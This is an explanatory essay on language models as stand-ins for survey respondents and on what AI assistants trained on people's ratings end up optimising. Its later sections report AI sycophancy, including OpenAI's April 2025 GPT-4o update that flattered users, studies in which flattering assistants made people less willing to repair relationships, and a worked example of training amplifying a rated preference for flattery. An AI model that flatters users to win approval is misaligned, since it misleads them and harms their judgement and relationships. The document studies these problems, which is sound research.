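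The researchers also tried to correct one of Claude's errors. It had predicted that people in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe would be about as satisfied as similar Americans, or more satisfied. The researchers added a sentence telling it that average satisfaction in sub-Saharan countries is usually lower than in most other regions. Its predictions for all four countries then fell below the American level but stayed above the survey answers. Its predictions for Latin America and elsewhere also shifted, although the added sentence didn't mention those places. The researchers knew which sentence to add only because interviewers had asked Africans how satisfied they were.

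The first version of the study, from July 2025, described language models as a promising and cheap alternative to surveys. The journal version, published that November as *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (2025), reports the same errors but concludes that the models "are not valid or ethical substitutes for direct human self-reports".

### Newer models as stand-ins

All four models are old, and three were small versions when released. Researchers have since tested much stronger models, mostly on opinions rather than life satisfaction. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces this work to Argyle and colleagues, who found that a model given people's demographic details could reproduce broad patterns in American political surveys. Critics soon showed that the models' answers could misrepresent how much people differ, and that the answers changed with the order and labelling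 of the answer options.

Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) describes a large recent test. Pew, an American polling organisation, gave Claude Opus 4.6 profiles of real members of its survey panel, and had the model answer as each of them. The *Methodology* (2026) calls these simulated people digital twins. There were between about 3,400 and 6,700 of them in each of three surveys. Across nearly 300 questions, the twins' results differed from the real ones by 12 percentage points on average. Some of the errors were far larger:

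| Statement | Real adults | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of how Donald Trump is doing his job | 34% | 46% |
| Have heard a lot about data centres | 25% | 3% |
| China benefits more than the United States from their trade | 42% | 98% |
| India has been getting stronger in recent years | 30% | 88% |

The last two rows come from a companion report, *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026). In that report, the twins also often avoided the ends of a scale. For instance, none said that "honest" describes Trump very well. A second companion, *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026), reports that when opinion questions offered "not sure" as an answer, real people chose it 16% of the time and the twins 4%.

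Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that the twins tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. This could easily happen if most members of a group receive the group's typical answer, because the group then has fewer dissenters and looks more different from the others. In the study of life satisfaction, by contrast, the models made countries look too similar. An analyst therefore couldn't correct simulated answers with a simple rule such as widening every difference.

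Some of Pew's questions were about current events that a model's training text may not cover, while a person's life satisfaction usually changes more slowly than the news. The results are a reason for caution about simulated respondents in general, but they don't show how well Opus 4.6 would predict Joan's answer of 7.

A simulated survey can also get every percentage right without containing realistic people. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared whole sets of answers, measuring how far each real respondent was from the nearest simulated one. On two American surveys, all six models they tested left some real people without a close match. In the main tests, the models did worse than a crude method that drew each answer separately from the real percentages, ignoring any link between a person's answers. Joan has a bad back, earns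 less than she could and rates her life fairly highly. If no simulated resident combines these things, a council can't use the simulation to find out what people like her need.

Other results are more favourable. Ku (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, gave three models Taiwanese voters' answers to some questions and had them predict the voters' answers to others. The models were right 52% of the time, within 6 percentage points of a statistical method trained on answers from the same population. Their accuracy ranged from 23% for views on sovereignty to 67% for attitudes to parties. The trained method's predictions also varied too little, which supports the view that bunching is a general problem of prediction, not one specific to language models. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*,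 report good results in 125 countries when models predicted what people believe about others' willingness to give money to fight climate change. National averages are easier to predict than one person's answer because individual differences cancel out.

### Choosing between two lives

The most impressive result concerns what people want from life. For *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) wrote 28 short biographies of imaginary people, covering work, family, friendships and death. The researchers varied details such as income and age at death, then showed Americans two biographies at a time and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was given the same choices before the results were public, so it couldn't have learned the answers from its training text.

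Two people who saw the same pair of lives agreed on which to choose 61% of the time, a correlation of 0.22. The correlation between GPT-5.4's choice and a person's was 0.33 when the model answered at once and 0.36 when it reasoned first. GPT-5.4's choice was therefore a better predictor of a person's choice than another person's was.

When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, about a quarter changed their minds. The model was much steadier, but that doesn't mean it knows people better than they know themselves. The researchers estimate that, after correcting for this inconsistency, about 80% of people on average share the majority's preference, and that the model identifies the majority's preference 86% to 92% of the time. They also used the choices to estimate how much income people would give up for a longer life or an easier job. When the model answered immediately, its valuations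 were within 50% of people's. When it reasoned first, they were off by 50% to 150%.

The order of the biographies also had a slight effect on people's answers. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, the effect was about five times as strong and in the opposite direction. Averaging over both orders would remove most of it, but such sensitivity to order would be strange in anything that understood the two lives.

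The finding most relevant to Joan is that details about each person did not noticeably improve the model's predictions. The researchers gave the model each person's age, sex, marital status and number of children, and in another test added their answers to eight questions about such things as money, work and risk. GPT-5.4 seems good at predicting what Americans in general want but very poor at predicting how any one of them differs. The older GPT-4o mini, one of the models in the study of life satisfaction, did worse at the general task too.

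### Whether a model needs a life of its own

Many people think that a language model can't understand well-being because it has never felt pain or enjoyment. Abdel Haq and colleagues consider a related objection, that such models are "stochastic parrots" which reproduce patterns in text without representing anything about what people value. On that view, a model that picks the better of two biographies is only picking the one that sounds nicer.

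They reply that the model learned from text written by people who have lived. That text includes Jane Austen on marriage, internet posts by people who regret their careers, and obituaries describing what mattered in a life. A doctor who has never had a migraine learns about migraines largely from her patients, and we don't dismiss her estimates because she hasn't had one. The results on income and length of life fit this reply better than the objection, since a model that responded only to pleasant wording would not be expected to trade income against length of life at roughly the rate people do.

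The ordinary regressions count against the objection, although the errors in predicted life satisfaction may seem to support it. Regressions have no experiences and are not trained on written accounts of them, yet they predicted satisfaction better than all four language models. They were fitted to tens of thousands of people's own answers. The accuracy of a prediction seems to depend on how much relevant testimony goes into it, not on whether the predictor has experiences.

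The models' data still has three kinds of gap. Some people write very little, or nothing that ends up in a training set, which may be why the errors were larger in countries with less internet use. People also don't write about things in proportion to how much they matter. Someone may write at length about the week she lost her job and never mention the years she spent getting used to a bad back. Finally, text written before a change in Joan's life can't include it. Pataranutaporn and colleagues note that neither regressions nor language models can detect a sudden bereavement or divorce that isn't in the data.

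The model may not know what pain is like, and Abdel Haq and colleagues don't claim that it understands anything in a deep sense. The council doesn't need it to, because the 6.1 is just a guess at Joan's answer. That guess is only as good as the answers it was based on, and the only direct way to check it is to ask her.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues allow that a model might occasionally come closer to the truth than a person who misreports how she is doing. If a model predicts 4 for someone who answers 7, she may be hiding something, or she may belong to a choir that is missing from the model's data. Her hourly ratings or her friends' opinions might show which is true, but the prediction can't. A council could use predictions to decide whom to visit first, as long as it also visited some residents at random, including those with good predicted scores. Otherwise it would miss the people who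 were doing badly despite those scores.

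## What happens when AI systems are trained on people's ratings

The council only wants to know Joan's life satisfaction, so a wrong guess of 6.1 does limited damage. Developers of AI assistants also predict people's answers, but they then train a system to write replies that are predicted to rate higher. They rely on ratings because nobody can write down a rule for what makes a reply helpful, but most people can say which of two replies they prefer.

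Suppose Joan has quarrelled with her sister and asks an assistant whether she was in the wrong. Answer A tells her that anyone with a back like hers would have lost their temper. Answer B says her sister had a point and suggests phoning her. Developers show raters many pairs like this and record which answer each rater prefers. They then fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score, r. The usual formula links the scores to the share of raters who prefer A:

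P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores mean that raters are evenly split. If answer A leads by one point, 73% of raters prefer it, and if it leads by two points, 88% do. If 70% of raters prefer the flattering answer, its lead is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

A reward model summarises raters' preferences, so it is a utility function in the economist's sense. As with von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, the zero is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. The size of a difference depends on how reliably raters favour one answer over another and does not measure how much good either answer does.

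*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that formulas of this kind treat people as noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose the option with the higher utility and make random mistakes when the options are close. But people also make systematic mistakes. If most raters overrate answers that agree with them, collecting more ratings will make the scores more precise without reducing their bias.

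Developers also pool their raters' choices. The 70% could mean that every rater prefers flattery seven times in ten, or that seven raters in ten always prefer it. It could also mean that seven raters slightly prefer answer A while the other three think it could lead Joan to lose her sister. The score is the same in each case because the comparisons, like the rankings in Pearce's kindergarten, don't record how much is at stake. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, no single default can capture every preference.

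### How training magnifies a preference

Once developers have a reward model, they adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. They usually subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from the original model, because otherwise the assistant could learn to produce nonsense that scores well.

Imagine that A and B are the only possible answers. Let p be the probability that the original model gives the flattering one, q the probability after training, and d the difference in reward. Training maximises

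q·d − λ·[q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))],

where λ is the strength of the penalty and the expression in square brackets measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. At the best value of q, raising it slightly would add exactly as much penalty as reward. Setting the derivative to zero gives

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × exp(d/λ).

The left-hand side is the odds of flattery after training. With d at 0.85 (0.8473 before rounding) and λ at 0.1, training multiplies the odds by about 4,780. A model that flattered people 1% of the time before training would then do so 98% of the time. Raising the penalty λ to 0.5 would multiply the odds by only 5.4, and the model would flatter people about 5% of the time.

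Training can also turn a majority preference among raters into an answer the model gives almost every time. Suppose the original model gave each answer half the time. With λ at 1, the trained model would flatter people 70% of the time, matching the share of raters who preferred flattery. With λ at 0.1, it would flatter them 99.98% of the time, and the three raters in ten who preferred the frank answer would almost never get it. In practice, training may stop short of this optimum, but it moves the model in the same direction.

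A proxy can therefore describe people well and still fail as a target. When only 1% of answers flatter anyone, and the other differences between answers give the scores a standard deviation of 1, flattery accounts for less than 1% of the variation in scores. A developer who checked a sample of these answers would find that the scores mostly reflected other qualities, such as accuracy and clarity. But after training, 98% of answers are flattering, and the check covered very few answers of that kind. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It does harm only if flattering answers leave people worse off than frank ones would have.

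### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which users' approval misled the company. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In training it, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

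Before the release, the model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery, and it released the update because the users had responded well. It started to withdraw the update on 28 April and has since described the release as "the wrong call".

OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, so nobody can say how much of the flattery came from training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The mistake in testing is clearer. OpenAI used people's approval both to train the model and, to a large extent, to judge the result. If users like being flattered, a more flattering model will score better on such a test.

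### Better ratings, worse judgement

Experiments can isolate the effect of flattery from everything else in an update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common flattery is. The 11 leading models they tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an internet forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

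In their most realistic experiment, 800 Americans each recalled a real dispute and discussed it for eight rounds with an assistant. Half had an assistant that endorsed their actions, and half had one that didn't. On seven-point scales, people with the flattering assistant rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of its answers 0.46 points higher and their likelihood of using it again 0.61 points higher. A developer who trained on those ratings would be training the assistant to make people more convinced they are right and less willing to repair their relationships.

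Nobody knows who was at fault in these disputes, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. In two other experiments, participants imagined being the person forum readers had blamed in a dispute, and flattery had even larger effects. These effects were the same whether participants believed the reply came from a person or a machine.

Part of the gap may also be due to the other assistant, which disapproved of what people had done and may have persuaded some of them to apologise. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral assistant, and they report that people often take neutral replies as approval.

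Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did compare a flattering assistant with a neutral one. In one of their studies, 1,099 people had a single conversation about a conflict. The flattering assistant didn't make people blame the other person more, or make them worse at seeing the other side, than the neutral one did. This suggests that Cheng and colleagues would have found smaller effects if they had used a neutral assistant as the comparison, although the two teams didn't measure the same things.

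Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial in which they randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant discussed a personal matter with it every other day. People with the flattering assistant felt more understood by it, found it more helpful and felt better after talking to it than people with the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their dealings with other people, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

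The difference is small, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory. They found no significant difference in how much time people spent with others, how understood they felt by others or how willing they were to admit the limits of their own views. A hedonist would have to weigh the better moods after each conversation against any loss during the rest of people's time, which the trial didn't record. Someone who thinks friendship is good in itself would worry about the lower satisfaction even if people's moods improved overall.

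In another of the studies, 500 people tried all three assistants without labels, and 54.6% still said they would most like to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one tended to say it gave the most objective advice.

### Whether chatbots make people lonelier

Trials of ordinary chatbots have produced less alarming results. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), some people talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day and others played word games. After three weeks, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or effects on their relationships. The chatbot users did report a stronger wish to connect with others after one week and after two.

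Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger trial with OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. On average, people became very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. But every group used a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes.

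The random assignments made little difference. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier at the end than those who chose their own, with a coefficient of 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4, but they were less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Those who used it longest each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent. People decided for themselves how long to talk, so heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

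*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) found that how close people felt to a chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. In the study, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, some had one that drew on a survey they had filled in, and the rest had one with no personal information. The paper also cites a 2025 trial by Kirk and colleagues in which access to earlier chats had no effect on people's social or emotional health, though it made them see the chatbot more as a friend than as a tool.

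On this evidence, using a chatbot for a few weeks barely changes most people's well-being. That should reassure people who expect chatbots to isolate their users, but it also counts against treating high ratings as a sign that users are much better off. All the trials were short, and an average can hide serious harm to a few people.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies have long trained systems on what people do rather than on their ratings. Twitter, now called X, ordered its feed by predicting whether a person would repost a tweet, reply to it or linger on it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this ordering gave people what they said they wanted.

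In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's system had chosen for each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. They mixed the tweets together and asked each person about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Users slightly preferred the system's choices overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, so engagement was partly useful as a guide. But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent ones. The tweets the system chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to political opponents (0.24). They left readers angrier (0.27), though also a little happier (0.12). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this system than with a chronological feed.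 If the company had measured its success by time spent, it wouldn't have seen that people wanted fewer of these political tweets.

The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger than Twitter's feed and left readers happier. It also contained less political hostility, almost entirely because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Asking people what they wanted therefore reduced some of the anger and hostility that clicking had encouraged, but it also gave them fewer tweets from people they disagreed with.

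The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and they measured reactions to individual tweets. They note that a study of Facebook and Instagram found that the ranking systems did not significantly affect hostility between political camps over up to three months.

### When the system changes what people want

People's preferences also change as they use a system, whereas the discussion so far has treated them as fixed and considered only the difficulty of measuring them. Twitter users are more likely to follow accounts that its ranking shows them, so even their chronological feed partly reflects what the system showed them earlier.

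Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this with emotional support in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. People recalled an important experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with a person or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of their preference. The AI was GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.6, depending on the experiment.

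Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support more highly than a person's. Ratings from people who chose to use a chatbot may therefore overstate how good it would seem to everyone else. Yet talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, including those who had wanted a person. The researchers also analysed a 28-day trial with 981 people, apparently the one that Fang and colleagues ran. Daily conversations shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal.

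Such shifts make it unclear which ratings developers should use. Suppose that in January, 40% of raters prefer flattering answers to frank ones, and after a month with a flattering assistant, 60% of the same people do. Both sets of ratings accurately record what people preferred at the time. With a penalty of 0.1, training on January's ratings lowers the odds of a flattering answer by a factor of about 58, while training on February's raises them by the same factor.

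If developers reward a system for the ratings it collects over many months, they also reward any behaviour that makes users easier to please, even if nobody intends this. An assistant that makes people fonder of flattery will later get better ratings for its flattery, so training will favour such an assistant. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, concludes that choices aren't always independent evidence of welfare, because a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create.

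A change in preferences isn't always a bad sign. A good piano teacher changes what her pupils want to hear, and some people who had wanted a human listener may have found the AI better than they expected. Researchers need to distinguish people who have learned something about their options from people who have become less able to enjoy the alternatives. They could have people stop using the assistant for a month and then ask again what they prefer. People who had learned something would probably still want it back, but so might people who had grown dependent on it. Researchers would therefore also need to look at how the rest of their lives had gone in the meantime.

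### The case for ratings

Ratings are useful for training because millions of people will give them for free. They also reveal failures that developers didn't think to test for, and OpenAI still says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Ratings also leave the decision with users. A developer who overrides their ratings has to rely on her own idea of what is good for Joan. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, accept that training on preferences does not necessarily help people flourish, since the method itself favours no particular values. But they warn that systems designed to improve people's lives can become paternalistic if they push users towards a narrow set of values. They think users should be able to authorise a system to hold them to their own longer-term goals, while others should be free to choose one that just follows instructions.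 If Joan wants comforting after a bad day and knows that the assistant is flattering her, it is hard to see why a company should refuse.

This argument is weaker when people don't know what they are getting. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described flattering assistants as objective, fair or honest. These participants wanted an outside opinion and thought they had received one, so their high ratings don't show that they chose to be flattered.

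Developers can improve ratings by choosing when and how to ask for them. A thumbs-up in the first few seconds mostly records how an answer felt to read. If developers ask Joan a week later, she might know whether the advice worked. They could also ask her to compare two answers after warning her that one was written to please her, or ask which answer she would want a friend to receive. The audit of Twitter gives some support for asking more reflective questions, because the posts users said they wanted made them less angry than the posts they engaged with.

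Delaying the rating helps most when events show people whether the advice was good. If an assistant gives Joan the wrong setting for her boiler, she will be cold by the evening and can say so. Delay helps less with her quarrel. If she takes the assistant's word that she was in the right, she won't phone her sister, so when the developers ask her a month later how good the advice was, she won't know what her sister would have said and may well give it a thumbs-up. In the three-week trial, repeated use didn't put people off the flattering assistant, and they continued to find it more helpful than other participants found the neutral one.

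## What AI systems that serve people could aim at instead

Developers who ask for ratings later, or more carefully, are still training an assistant to win approval. Researchers have proposed several other aims, which would lead to different treatment of the same person. Suppose Colin's closest friend moves abroad, and Colin starts talking to a companion app, a chatbot that acts as a friend. In January he talks to it for half an hour each evening. By June he talks to it for four hours, has dropped his Tuesday pub quiz, and wants the app to message him at work. He gives every conversation a thumbs-up. An app trained on ratings or time spent would do as he asks.

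Colin may be right to ask, since chatbots barely changed most people's well-being in short trials. But his thumbs-up doesn't show how the rest of his life is going.

### What Colin would want on reflection

A developer could aim to give Colin what he would want if he knew more and had thought about it longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe how a system might do this by treating his requests as evidence, allowing for the ways people reason badly, and inferring what he would come to want. If Colin hasn't realised that the quiz team will replace him by autumn, the app would act on what he'd prefer if he knew. The values are still meant to be his own, and the app would no longer profit from his mistakes.

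It is hard to infer what Colin values from his behavior, because his four hours a day could mean either that he values these conversations and chooses well or that he would be happier with friends and chooses badly. In the extreme case, someone with reward function R who always picks the best option behaves exactly like someone with reward function −R who always picks the worst. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that even a preference for simpler explanations can't rule out such absurd ones. Developers therefore have to give the system assumptions about which mistakes people make.

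More information may not settle the matter either. In January, Colin thought an evening with friends was worth the effort, but by June he found people tiring. He might have known all the relevant facts both times. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when preferences drift, or adapt to an addictive environment, the later ones needn't be better informed than the earlier ones. The app could combine his past, present and future preferences, but nobody knows how much weight each should get.

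In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version for all of humanity, called coherent extrapolated volition. A superintelligent system would do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed and had longer to deliberate. Laukkonen and colleagues don't assume that people's ideas of a good life would converge under those conditions. Even when applied to one person, the proposal allows an app to overrule Colin based on what a wiser Colin would want, although nobody can ask that wiser Colin.

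### An assistant that asks

The app could ask the actual Colin instead. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described this as a game, now called an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share one reward but only the person knows what earns it. The machine starts with guesses about the reward and revises them based on what the person says and does. Because those guesses may be wrong, it has a reason to ask questions.

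Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply the idea to assistants built on language models. Their system, REVOIR, estimates whether a question is worth the user's trouble. Suppose the app thinks there is a 60% chance that Colin wants more conversation and a 40% chance that he wants help meeting people. A correct guess is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and answering a question costs him 0.1. If his answer settles the matter, the values are:

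Act at once: 0.6

Ask first: 1 − 0.1 = 0.9

The app should therefore ask. But if Colin would correct a wrong guess, also at a cost of 0.1, the app can do better by acting first:

Act, then accept correction: 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.96

He now has to explain himself only when the guess is wrong. REVOIR often reached this conclusion in tests where users could correct it. In a household planning test where it had to learn people's preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of those preferences, compared with 44% for a system trained to ask questions. It also asked about a fifth as many questions as that system. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked for less clarification when set to reason for longer.

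Colin might not correct the app, though. If it wrongly assumes that he wants more conversation, he gets more pleasant evenings and may never notice the mistake. If there is only a 50% chance that he corrects it, acting first is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.78, and asking is once again better. An app that expects people to correct its bad guesses will ask too little when the mistake is enjoyable.

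These experiments also make the user's part easier than it is in real life. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests, a language model played the user, and the researchers told it what the user wanted. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) likewise trains a model with a simulated user that has access to the user's true intent. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), the questions come from another AI agent, and the assistant's reward is its accuracy minus a penalty for every clarifying question and every word. *AssistanceZero* (2025) instead had sixteen people build a structure in the video game Minecraft, alone and with three different assistants. Only the player could see the plan for the structure, whereas Colin has no plan to look at.

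In the standard game, a person's aim is fixed from the start. If talking to an app makes Colin fonder of it, a system built on this assumption will treat his new fondness as a preference he had all along.

### Rules for the job

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, so their preferences are evidence of what matters to them and can be incomplete or out of date. The raters who train assistants mostly judge whether an answer is helpful or truthful, not whether it improves their own lives. A single score can work for shopping or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade cost against quality, but it is a poor guide for a system that takes part in someone's life for years.

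They propose that each system should follow norms suited to its role, negotiated by the people it affects. A good assistant, in their view, doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, and it leaves hard choices to him. It lets his values change without manipulating them, and it won't harm other people on his behalf.

Suppose the norms for companion apps forbade them to claim to miss a user, plead with him to stay or disparage his friends. The app could still give Colin his four hours and message him at work, but it couldn't make him feel guilty about going to the quiz. These norms would block some of the easiest ways to increase engagement without requiring anyone to decide how many hours are good for him.

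Such norms connect to people's lives through the experience of those who negotiate them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving priority to the people a harm would affect most, partly because they tend to know most about it. Developers have begun to consult the public, though not about companion apps in particular. Laukkonen and colleagues describe a project in which a demographically representative sample of a thousand people drafted principles for an Anthropic model. The resulting model was less biased on several social measures and did equally well on other tests. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people worldwide about the rules for its models. It changed some of the rules but rejected other proposals, such as custom political content, because of the risks.

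Someone as isolated as Colin may be the least likely to join such a panel. A norm that suits most users could also be wrong for others. For example, a two-hour limit might send Colin back to the quiz but would leave a housebound woman with nobody to talk to. Where people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would sometimes rely on the norms those people would agree to in a hypothetical negotiation, but this again requires guessing what people would want on reflection.

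### Goals that the user sets

An app could follow all these norms and still be the reason Colin stays at home. Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that safety rules define what a system mustn't do but not what it should be good for. They propose "positive alignment", which means building systems that remain safe and also actively help people flourish, as users and their communities understand flourishing.

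Suppose in January, Colin tells the app that he wants to see friends twice a week and asks it to hold him to this. On a Tuesday in June, he asks for another hour. The app reminds him of the quiz and offers to talk afterwards, though he can overrule it or change the goal. Laukkonen and colleagues call this consented guidance, as opposed to goals imposed by someone else. They would judge the app partly by whether it builds people's ability to manage without it. If Colin starts ringing friends without a reminder, the app has helped him, even though he uses it less.

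This aim uses Colin's own words, and it keeps his mood at nine in the evening from overriding what he cares about. But his goal may be out of date by June. He may have learned that he prefers quiet evenings, and it isn't obvious why a wish from January should count for more. He might also say from the beginning that the app is the only friend he wants, which would leave it with nothing to hold him to. And if Haybron is right that people seldom assess their lives as a whole, many users will have no goal ready. They will probably choose from whatever list the company offers, and the company may earn more when they stay on the app.

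### Scores for well-being

Developers could instead measure how Colin is doing and try to improve that. If the app asked him every week how lonely he felt, his answers might reveal a problem that his thumbs-up ratings don't show. For example, he might enjoy every conversation but be lonelier by June.

Training on the answers would be risky because people can change what they mean by a score. Colin has 70 units of satisfaction and answers 5 out of 10 because he imagines a best possible life worth 140. Suppose the app persuades him that close friendship was never realistic for a man like him, and his best possible life falls to 100. He would now answer 10 × 70 / 100 = 7. Training would reward the app for the two extra points even though his life is no better.

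Using the scores only to evaluate a finished system is safer, provided that they come from the people it serves. In two prominent benchmarks, the scores come from other sources.

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 language models with 1,229 questions about seven areas of life, including relationships, health, finances and faith. Some questions had correct answers. For the others, language models acting as experts graded the replies. The best models scored 72 out of 100. To penalise uneven results, the researchers combined the scores for the seven areas with a geometric mean, as the UNDP does for the Human Development Index.

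Harvard researchers had developed six of the areas. Gloo, the company behind the benchmark, added faith and spirituality, citing research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) openly ties its evaluation to one religion. Colin may want an app that suggests going to church if he is a Christian, but he may find the suggestion intrusive if he isn't. Tests like these are useful to people who share the values behind them, but less suitable for training one model that everybody will use.

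*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models on 809 measures of behaviour, such as whether a model helps a student to reason or just does the homework. Another language model played teenage and adult users in six-turn conversations, and a third model judged the 48,540 transcripts. The models behaved as experts would want in 68.7% of the tests for good behaviour, but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the tests for harm.

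Human experts reviewed some of the conversations, and their majority view matched the automated judge's in 83.3% of them. Agreement beyond chance was 0.667, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect match. The judge is therefore a fair stand-in for the experts, but this agreement doesn't show that the behaviour they approve of makes users better off. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues accept that researchers must eventually relate such behaviour to what happens to people. Six-turn conversations also can't show how six months of evening conversations would affect Colin.

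Trials with real users have been much smaller, but they at least measure users' own reports:

| Study | Who scores | Whether users report how they are |
|---|---|---|
| Hilliard and colleagues, 2025 | Answer keys, and language models playing experts | No |
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026 | A language model, with experts checking a sample | No, the users are simulated |
| Fang and colleagues' four-week trial, 2025 | 981 users | Yes, on loneliness, socialising and dependence |
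| Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, 2026 | 1,364 participants | Yes, including on their dealings with other people |

### Room to change his mind

Ruan worries that an AI agent could do everything Colin asks while gradually making it harder for him to want anything else. On Ruan's theory, a system's value depends on how much it adds to people's lasting capability to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. That capability includes being able to refuse, to leave and to revise one's aims.

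Ruan proposes minimum standards, including protection from manipulation and severe isolation. No amount of enjoyment could make up for falling below one. Companies could never use engagement as the only measure of welfare. Ruan also advises against turning flourishing into a single reward for a model to maximise. The system would instead work within limits while independent bodies monitored several indicators.

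An auditor who followed this approach would want to know whether Colin could stop using the app. Can he cancel in one step, without repeated prompts to reconsider? Does he still have people he could ring? If so, using it four hours a day may be harmless. If he has lost touch with everyone he knew, the auditor would be concerned even if Colin felt content and gave the app the highest rating. These checks would help detect a system that had made its user easier to please, even if his ratings, weekly scores and possibly his stated goals didn't reveal it.

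But many good things in life make it harder to change course. Joan's choir takes up her Thursdays, and a marriage or a religious vow closes off far more. An auditor would have to distinguish a commitment from a trap, and often nobody can tell whether a person can leave until they try. Ruan leaves the exact floors to democratic, professional and community decisions and reports no trial of the approach.

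### The charge of paternalism

Critics can object that Colin is an adult who asked for company. A bookseller doesn't refuse to sell a novel to a customer who should spend more time with other people. Most of these proposals let someone else's idea of a good life interfere with what Colin wants, and the people who write the rules probably have more friends than he does. If they are wrong, they will take comfort away from someone who has little of it.

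Laukkonen and colleagues share some of this concern. They ask when a system may resist what a person says he wants and who has the standing to decide what flourishing is, and they don't claim to have settled either question. Their main reply is that people can consent to such help. People hire doctors and lawyers for their judgement as well as their obedience, and still make the final decision themselves. The comparison is only partly reassuring. A lawyer who bills by the hour also gains when a case drags on, but a professional body can punish her for it. A companion app would need similar supervision.

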